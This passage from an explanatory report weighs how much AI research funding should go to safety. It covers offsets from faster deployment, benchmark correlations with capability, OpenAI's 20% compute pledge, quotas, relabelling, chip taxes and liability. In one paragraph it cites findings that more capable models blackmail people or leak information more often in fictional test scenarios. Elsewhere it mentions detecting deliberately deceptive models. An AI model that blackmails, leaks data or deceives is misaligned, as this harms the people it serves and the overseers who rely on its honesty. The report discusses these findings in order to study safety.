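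If a project lowers the risk per system by a fraction *r*, growth in deployment of *r*/(1 − *r*) cancels the reduction in total risk. A 5% reduction per system is cancelled if deployment grows by 5.3%, and a 50% reduction is cancelled if deployment doubles.

If companies release the same systems earlier, instead of releasing more of them, there is less time for other safety work. If that work lowers the risk per system by 30% a year, releasing everything seven and a half months sooner would cancel the project's 20% reduction. If it lowers the risk by only 10% a year, the systems would have to be released more than two years sooner to cancel the reduction.

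Faster deployment also increases the benefits of AI. At 25 releases a year, the expected loss over ten years is still 180% of a year's consumption, but the gains rise from 500% to 625%, assuming they grow in proportion to releases, so people are better off even though total risk hasn't fallen. If the ten-year risk were 10% instead, AI would do more harm than good with or without the project, and a speed-up of more than about 38% would leave people worse off than they would be without it.

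Funding more safety research can raise the chance of disaster if it leads a company to build more capable AI. Suppose a company chooses a level of capability *C* and gets a payoff of *C* + 10 if nothing goes wrong, where 10 is what it would have without AI, and zero after a disaster. The chance that nothing goes wrong is e^(−*C*/*S*), where *S* is the amount of safety research the company can draw on. The company does best by choosing *C* = *S* − 10. If *S* is 20, it chooses 10 and the chance of disaster is 39%. If outside funders double *S* to 40, it chooses 30 and the chance rises to 53%. But if the company has no use for capability beyond 10, doubling *S* cuts the chance from 39% to 22%.

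Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies also compete with each other. In the model, competition can cancel all the benefit of a safety breakthrough. But once companies reach a performance level that is too expensive to exceed, further safety improvements always lower the risk. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice, because such an increase requires restrictive assumptions.

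Other models suggest when the offset would be large. In one, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more companies enter the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. Safety research that lowered the risk far enough could therefore start a race that the higher risk had prevented.

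There is little direct evidence on how companies behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development paid more and gave faster progress, but made a setback more likely for a participant who won or tied. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, a funder should expect the largest offset when a safety method reaches a company that is behind.

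### What safety benchmarks measure

A funder who wants to know whether a safety project will mainly advance capabilities might start with the benchmark the project aims to improve. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether such benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into one capabilities score for each model, which accounted for 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capabilities score, from 100% for an identical ranking to −100% for the reverse.

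| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises what is morally right or wrong | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Resists jailbreak prompts written by people | −31% |
| Doesn't just agree with the user | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 68%. A company could therefore raise many safety scores just by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they warn that researchers applying for grants have a similar incentive.

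The high correlations are mainly a reason to doubt that a grant would make a difference, because a property that improves with every larger model will probably improve without one. The negative correlations suggest which problems may get worse unless someone works on them. But the study compared finished models, so it doesn't show how much any particular safety technique raises capability.

A later paper, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), gives reasons to treat such correlations cautiously. It tested up to 22 models from 2024–25 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge when accuracy was averaged across safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when the score counted only how often a model correctly judged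 a safe record to be safe. The second correlation had been 0.85 on the first nine models. On the benchmark's headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between general knowledge and avoiding such behaviour). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several other benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Funders can therefore expect greater capability to improve some safety properties and worsen others.

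### Spillovers between farms and regions

Agricultural economists have measured spillovers for decades. Alston (2002) wrote in *Spillovers* that research from other states or countries might account for half or more of the measured growth in a state's or nation's farm productivity. Arkoh and Van der Sluis estimated in *Spillovers and Their Impacts on the Returns to Agricultural Research and Development* that public research in the United States returned 9–15% a year to the state that paid for it, but 19–28% when they included gains in other states.

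When one state's research spills over to its neighbours, the effect is usually beneficial, so a state that ignores its neighbours' gains will spend too little on research. In AI, spillovers from safety research to capabilities may help or harm people, so an analyst has to estimate whether the effect is good or bad as well as how large it is.

Arkoh and Van der Sluis found that their results depended heavily on how they modelled the spread of knowledge, which similar growing conditions predicted better than distance did. The equivalent in AI might be whether a technique fits into the process companies use to train their products. RLHF and rewards based on probes fit into that process. A test of whether a model helps people evade checks on DNA orders mostly doesn't, so it is less likely to advance capabilities.

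### Choosing projects when effects spill over

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term differential technological development for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A funder who accepts that aim still needs a rule for choosing projects.

One option is to score each project by its net effect on risk. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika ask researchers to report effects on general capabilities alongside safety results, to show that total risk has fallen. Net effect is the right measure in principle, but it is often a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Suppose a project lowers the risk per system by 5%, and other safety work lowers it by 30% a year. If the project also brings AI forward by four weeks, risk falls by 2% overall, but if it brings AI forward by 16 weeks, risk rises by 6%. Christiano and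 the critic disagreed by about that much over ChatGPT, even after its release.

Funders could instead choose the safety projects that advance capabilities least. This needs less forecasting, but it can reject the most useful work. A project that lowers risk by 10% but brings AI forward by four weeks has a net effect of cutting risk by about 7%, yet this rule would rank it below one that lowers risk by 1% and doesn't advance capabilities. The rule also discourages research that makes safety measures easier to adopt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by using them, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's capability scores. Choosing the project that advances capabilities less therefore works better as a tie-breaker between projects with similar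 safety benefits than as the main test.

A third approach is to require every capabilities project to pay for its own safety tests and repairs. Spending on safety would then grow automatically with spending on capabilities. But weak requirements can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, for instance if the company responds by leaving more of the safety work to the specialist. Stronger, well-placed rules can improve both safety and performance.

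Even under a strong requirement, teams would mostly fund the work their own projects need to pass. A team with a release date has little reason to study a danger that may appear only in much later systems, or to build a test that mainly helps its rivals, so funders would still need a separate budget for that research.

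## What companies, governments and philanthropists can each change

No single funder decides what share of AI research goes to safety. Companies control most of the money, governments can tax or regulate them, and philanthropists add comparatively small sums. The best use of one funder's budget therefore depends on what the others spend and how they respond to new funding.

Additionality is the part of a funder's effect that would not have happened without that funder. It is smaller when there is crowding out, meaning that others spend less on something once a new funder starts paying for it. If a foundation pays for a test that a company would have built anyway, the foundation has in effect paid for whatever the company does with the money it saves. Agricultural funders try to avoid this by paying for research that private firms leave undone, as Fuglie and colleagues recommend.

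### A billion dollars from a philanthropist

Suppose the ideal safety share for the world is 10%, and a philanthropist has $1 billion for AI research. By the earlier estimates, others already spend $50 billion on capabilities research and $2.6 billion on safety research. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| Use of the $1 billion | Capabilities ($ billion) | Safety ($ billion) | Safety share |
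|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 50 | 2.6 | 4.9% |
| 90% to capabilities, 10% to safety | 50.9 | 2.7 | 5.0% |
| All to safety | 50 | 3.6 | 6.7% |
| All to safety, but companies move 50 cents per dollar from safety to capabilities | 50.5 | 3.1 | 5.8% |

A philanthropist who divided $1 billion in the ideal split, 10% to safety and 90% to capabilities, would barely change the world's share. If returns are logarithmic, as the parity rule assumes, the good that the next dollar does is proportional to a programme's ideal share divided by its current funding. With funding in billions of dollars, that is 10/2.6, or 3.8, for safety and 90/50, or 1.8, for capabilities. If the whole $1 billion went to safety, the figure for safety would still be 2.8. Safety would need about $3 billion more to reach 10% of the total, so a philanthropist with less than that would do the most good by spending it all on safety.

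The conclusion changes if other donors are about to give the same $3 billion, as Anthropic's co-founders could easily do. Their gifts would close the gap, and 90% of the extra billion should then go to capabilities. A philanthropist therefore has to forecast other donors' gifts as well as companies' budgets.

If companies cut their own safety spending by 50 cents for each dollar given, the gift adds only half as much to safety. Whether it should still go to safety depends on what companies do with the savings. If they spend them on capabilities research, the last dollar of the gift does 2.5 units of good (half of 3.2 for safety plus half of 1.8 for capabilities), which is more than the 1.8 it would do if given directly to capabilities. If they pay the savings out to shareholders, it does only 1.6, and the last part of the gift would do slightly more good in capabilities. But that assumes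 companies wouldn't cut their capabilities spending in response to a gift there. If a gift to either field would lead them to cut their own spending on it by the same proportion, safety is again the better choice.

No one knows how much of their own safety work companies would cut if outside groups did more, and the amount probably varies by project. A company can easily drop a test that an outside group now runs for it, but outside groups wouldn't be replacing company work if they did something the company was never going to do, such as comparing its models with its rivals' and publishing the results.

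Philanthropists can also try to change what others spend. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) describes a $700,000 gift from the Good Ventures foundation that supports Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in speaking publicly about AI risk. One percentage point of the $52.6 billion is $526 million. On the assumptions above, the gift does more good than $700,000 of safety research if it has more than about a 0.3% chance of raising the world's share by one point for a year. That doesn't seem unreasonable, though it would be very hard to tell afterwards whether the gift had caused the increase.

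### Safety work that companies will pay for

Some safety research pays for itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and what business customers want, because "businesses value trust and reliability." A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data, but it won't pay more to reduce the chance of extinction, because it would benefit just as much if a competitor paid.

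Here are three invented projects, each with a cost of $10 million.

| Project | Extra revenue ($ million) | Harm avoided for other people ($ million) | Subsidy needed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false answers | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Better misuse filter | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Deception test shared with rivals | 2 | 40 | 8 |

The company will fund the work on false answers without help, so a grant for it achieves nothing. The deception test has the largest benefit for other people, but the misuse filter is the better buy for an outside funder because each dollar of subsidy avoids $10 of harm, compared with $5 for the deception test. However, only the company knows the revenue figures, and it has a strong incentive to tell a funder that the work on false answers isn't profitable either.

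Competition lowers the share further. Suppose two companies each choose between a 10% and a 5% safety share. Choosing 10% instead of 5% brings a benefit of 3 to both companies, because a serious accident at either would lead to distrust and new rules for both. But if only one company chooses 5%, it takes customers worth 8 from the other. The table gives one company's payoff.

| | Rival chooses 10% | Rival chooses 5% |
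|---|---|---|
| Company chooses 10% | 6 | −5 |
| Company chooses 5% | 11 | 0 |

Each company earns more by putting 5% of its research effort into safety than by putting in 10%, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose 5% and get 0, although each would get 6 if something bound them both to 10%.

This is a simplification, but real companies do describe such pressure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its stock market filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. But competition hasn't eliminated voluntary safety spending. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and it is paying for its new monitoring itself instead of billing customers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports.

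Company law gives directors some room to resist the pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware required them to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. Neither duty sets a minimum for safety research, so a director could honestly conclude that staying ahead of less careful rivals best serves the mission and vote to spend the money on capabilities.

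### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to devote a share of resources to AI safety. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised that, over the following four years, it would devote to that problem 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. The team did publish one study, on weak models supervising stronger ones, but a source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it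 had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25.

These sources were anonymous and some had lost a dispute inside the company, but they agreed with each other and with Leike's public account. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a later magazine investigation, is weaker evidence. It puts the actual allocation at 1–2%, often on the oldest hardware.

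One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The differences are large because AI companies' computing power grows so quickly. Suppose a company has 100 chips when it makes the pledge and doubles the number every year. Over the four years it has 100, 200, 400 and 800 chips, which adds up to 1,500 chip-years, where one chip-year is one chip running for a year.

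| Reading of the pledge | Chip-years for safety | Share of four-year total | Share in fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all chips, each year | 300 | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the original 100 chips, each year | 80 | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| A fifth of the original 100 chips, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% | 0.6% |

OpenAI's wording fits either of the smaller amounts. Most people who heard "20%" probably imagined the largest.

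The purpose of the computing power also became broader. After Leike's criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% for what The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* called "safety measures". The company told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work in every team. Under that definition, filters for today's chatbot could count towards a promise about controlling superintelligence. The pledge's four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep it in its narrowest sense.

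### Disclosures and commitments in 2026

Companies now publish more, but little of it is about shares of research. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research computing power covers one week. OpenAI's figure of roughly 20% for its new monitoring is a share of the computing being monitored, and The Next Web notes that the company hasn't disclosed how much of its total computing that is. If it is a quarter, the monitoring adds 5% to the company's computing. This 20% is also different from the 20% in the pledge, which was for research on controlling future systems rather than for monitoring current ones.

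Outsiders are also getting more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. They examine whether safety measures work, which you can't tell from a spending figure.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies on their safety practices. Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led five of the six categories, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A philanthropist deciding which company's safety team to help might learn more from these grades than from headcounts. But the grades depend on reviewers' opinions, and a company could improve its grade by publishing a better policy without doing more research.

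### Grants, public institutes and taxes

Unlike philanthropists, governments can raise money from AI companies and make them all follow the same rule, which removes the disadvantage of being the only careful one.

Government grants, like private ones, should pay for work that would not happen otherwise. In announcing a grant for independent research, OpenAI argued that leading companies are best placed to do alignment work that requires the newest models and a lot of computing power. This claim serves OpenAI's interests, but it is plausible. It suggests that public grants should go first to theory, cheap experiments on smaller models, and studies of risks that no company would want to publicise. A government could also help outsiders do more by buying computing power for them or requiring companies to give them access to their models.

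A public research institute can compare companies' models and publish the results without worrying about sales. It can also use classified knowledge of weapons. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. Anthropic alone may spend $540 million a year, more than six times as much, on computing power for safety research. An institute with a budget near $84 million could therefore do a lot to check the companies' work but couldn't replace it.

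A tax on AI chips would raise far more. If buyers spend $200 billion a year on AI chips, a 1% tax would raise about $2 billion a year. If all of that went to safety research, and nobody cut existing budgets, the world's safety share would rise from 4.9% to 8.4%. A tax of about 1.5% would bring the share to 10%.

The tax has a big advantage over a required spending share because the money leaves the company, so the company can't meet its obligation by relabeling existing work. Tax officials would only have to count chips, which are expensive physical objects from a few manufacturers. Only whoever spent the revenue would have to decide what qualifies as safety research.

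But a chip tax would fall equally on safe and dangerous uses. A chip that runs a hospital's scheduling assistant would bear the same tax as one that trains a model to find security flaws, and safety researchers would pay it too unless they got a rebate. Buyers might also move their data centres abroad, and a later government could spend the revenue on something else.

### Where the one-third figure came from

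Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, reports that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for giving safety as much as half of the total, a one-to-one ratio. The open letter they signed with more than 20 other academics in October 2023 asked for at least a third. *Science* published the letter as a paper in May 2024 with the same minimum.

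*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. It justifies this share by citing "the stakes" and by saying that a third would be comparable to what these funders spend on capabilities. It also cites a 2021 list of unsolved research problems, which can show that there is plenty to do but not how much money the work needs.

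Neither reason implies that safety should get a third of the effort. High stakes alone don't determine a share, as the ten-unit example showed. If the aim is to give safety and capabilities comparable shares, a third for safety still leaves up to two-thirds for capabilities, which is twice as much. The shares would be equal only if another third went to work that is neither.

The rest of the paper has better arguments for spending more. Bengio and colleagues expect many safety problems to persist as models improve. They also argue that few people have worked on these problems and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. These arguments support a share above the paper's present figure of 1–3% of publications, but they don't favor 33% over 10% or 50%.

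Their definition is also broad, covering bias reduction, representing the values of many populations and defending against AI-enabled crime, as well as preventing loss of control. A company that counted all of this might find its current share well above 5%. The proposed fraction is best understood as a demand for a large change, since a round fraction is easier to remember than a range with assumptions attached.

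In January 2026, Hinton used a different number, saying in the University of Toronto's article that 99% of corporate investment goes to making models smarter and 1% to safety. He also said that philanthropists fund most safety work. He gave no source. The 1% is close to the wiki estimate for all AI investment, but it isn't directly comparable to the one-third target, which is a share of research budgets.

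His remark about philanthropists is harder to accept. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, expected to give about $1 billion in 2026, which would equal 1% of $100 billion. But Anthropic's computing power for safety research may cost more than half a billion dollars a year by itself, so companies together probably spend at least as much as philanthropists.

### Fixed quotas and relabelling

A quota such as "one-third of research spending" is easy to understand, and a regulator can apply it to every company at once. It doesn't require agreement about the probability of extinction, and the amount it requires grows with the research budget.

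The obvious weakness of a reported safety share is that a company can raise it by relabelling work it already does. Suppose a company spends 100 units on research and calls 5 of them safety. Another 30 go to training models to follow instructions, make fewer mistakes and refuse abusive requests. The company has always called this product work, but it could defend calling it safety, which would raise its reported share to 35%. Alternatively, it could reclassify 85 units of capabilities research as "product development". Its research budget would shrink to 15 units, and the original 5 units of safety research would make up a third of it.

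Even a company that wanted to comply honestly might struggle. One-third of the $52.6 billion total is $17.5 billion, nearly seven times the $2.6 billion currently spent on safety. If safety spending could grow by 50% a year without much waste, reaching that level would take almost five years, even if the total stayed constant. An immediate quota would almost force companies to relabel other research as safety work, much as some researchers relabeled their work when Congress suddenly increased funding for Alzheimer's disease. A quota that rose in steps would be easier to meet with real safety work.

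Limits on one category can also move activity into another. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons in August 2026, the chips allocated to those models fell by 59.2% within a week, while the chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If Astra models had been using about 23% of the chips beforehand, total use would not have changed. A company could deliberately make the same kind of shift to evade a rule, though OpenAI was not doing so.

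An auditable quota would need tight definitions, and the history of OpenAI's pledge shows where most of them have to go.

| What to define | What a company could do otherwise | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total research | Call capabilities research product development | Count all work to train or improve models, in any department |
| Safety research | Relabel product work | Count projects mainly meant to reduce listed risks, and a fixed fraction of mixed ones |
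| Unit | Give safety teams old chips | Weight chip-hours by performance, and add pay at cost |
| Baseline | Use a figure from years ago | Use the current year's total |
| Timing | Postpone the spending | Require a minimum every quarter |

The rule for what counts as safety research would cause the most arguments. A regulator could leave the classification to outside auditors with access to project records, who would only need to check a sample. Suppose a company reports a 35% share, and auditors examine a random 100 of its many safety projects, all of similar cost. If they decide that 40 don't qualify, their best estimate of the true share is 21%, with sampling error putting it between about 18% and 24%. That is enough to show that the company has missed a one-third quota. Auditors would find it much harder to catch a company that had chosen projects to satisfy them instead of to reduce risk.

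### Regulating outcomes instead

Suppose one company could make its systems acceptably safe by spending 10% of its research budget on safety, while another, with a more dangerous design, would need to spend 40%. A quota requiring both to spend a third would make the first waste 23% of its budget and still leave the second's systems unsafe. A rule about the result, such as a maximum level of risk, would let each company find the cheapest way to meet it. Unlike a quota, it would also reward companies for choosing safer designs.

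Bengio and colleagues recommend several rules alongside their spending target. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system keeps risk below a set limit, and governments would employ experts to check it. Developers would also be legally liable for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented. Companies would then have a financial reason to invest in safety, even if they didn't label the spending that way.

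Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $1 billion a year. It will spend too little on prevention even if the courts work perfectly. Expected liability for extinction is zero, because nobody would be left to sue.

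Safety cases avoid that problem because the company has to make its argument before anything goes wrong, but they depend on measurement. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, so they recommend large safety margins. Until tests improve, regulators will sometimes approve dangerous systems and block safe ones. In the meantime, a spending requirement is easier to enforce, and some of the money could go towards better tests.

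Governments and philanthropists can also pay for outcomes. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes it to a given standard. A funder could promise $500 million for a test that catches 95% of deliberately deceptive models with few false alarms. It would pay nothing if everyone failed, and it wouldn't have to judge whose research counted as safety. But a prize suits only goals the funder can specify in advance, and small research groups may not be able to wait years for the money.

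Neither rules about outcomes nor rules for individual projects would provide money for methods that every company can use. A pooled fund can pay for this work, with companies contributing and outsiders choosing the projects. The Alignment Project already does this on a small, voluntary scale. OpenAI's contribution helped bring it to more than £27 million, according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about 0.03% of what it will spend on research computing this year if half of its $50 billion computing budget goes to research.
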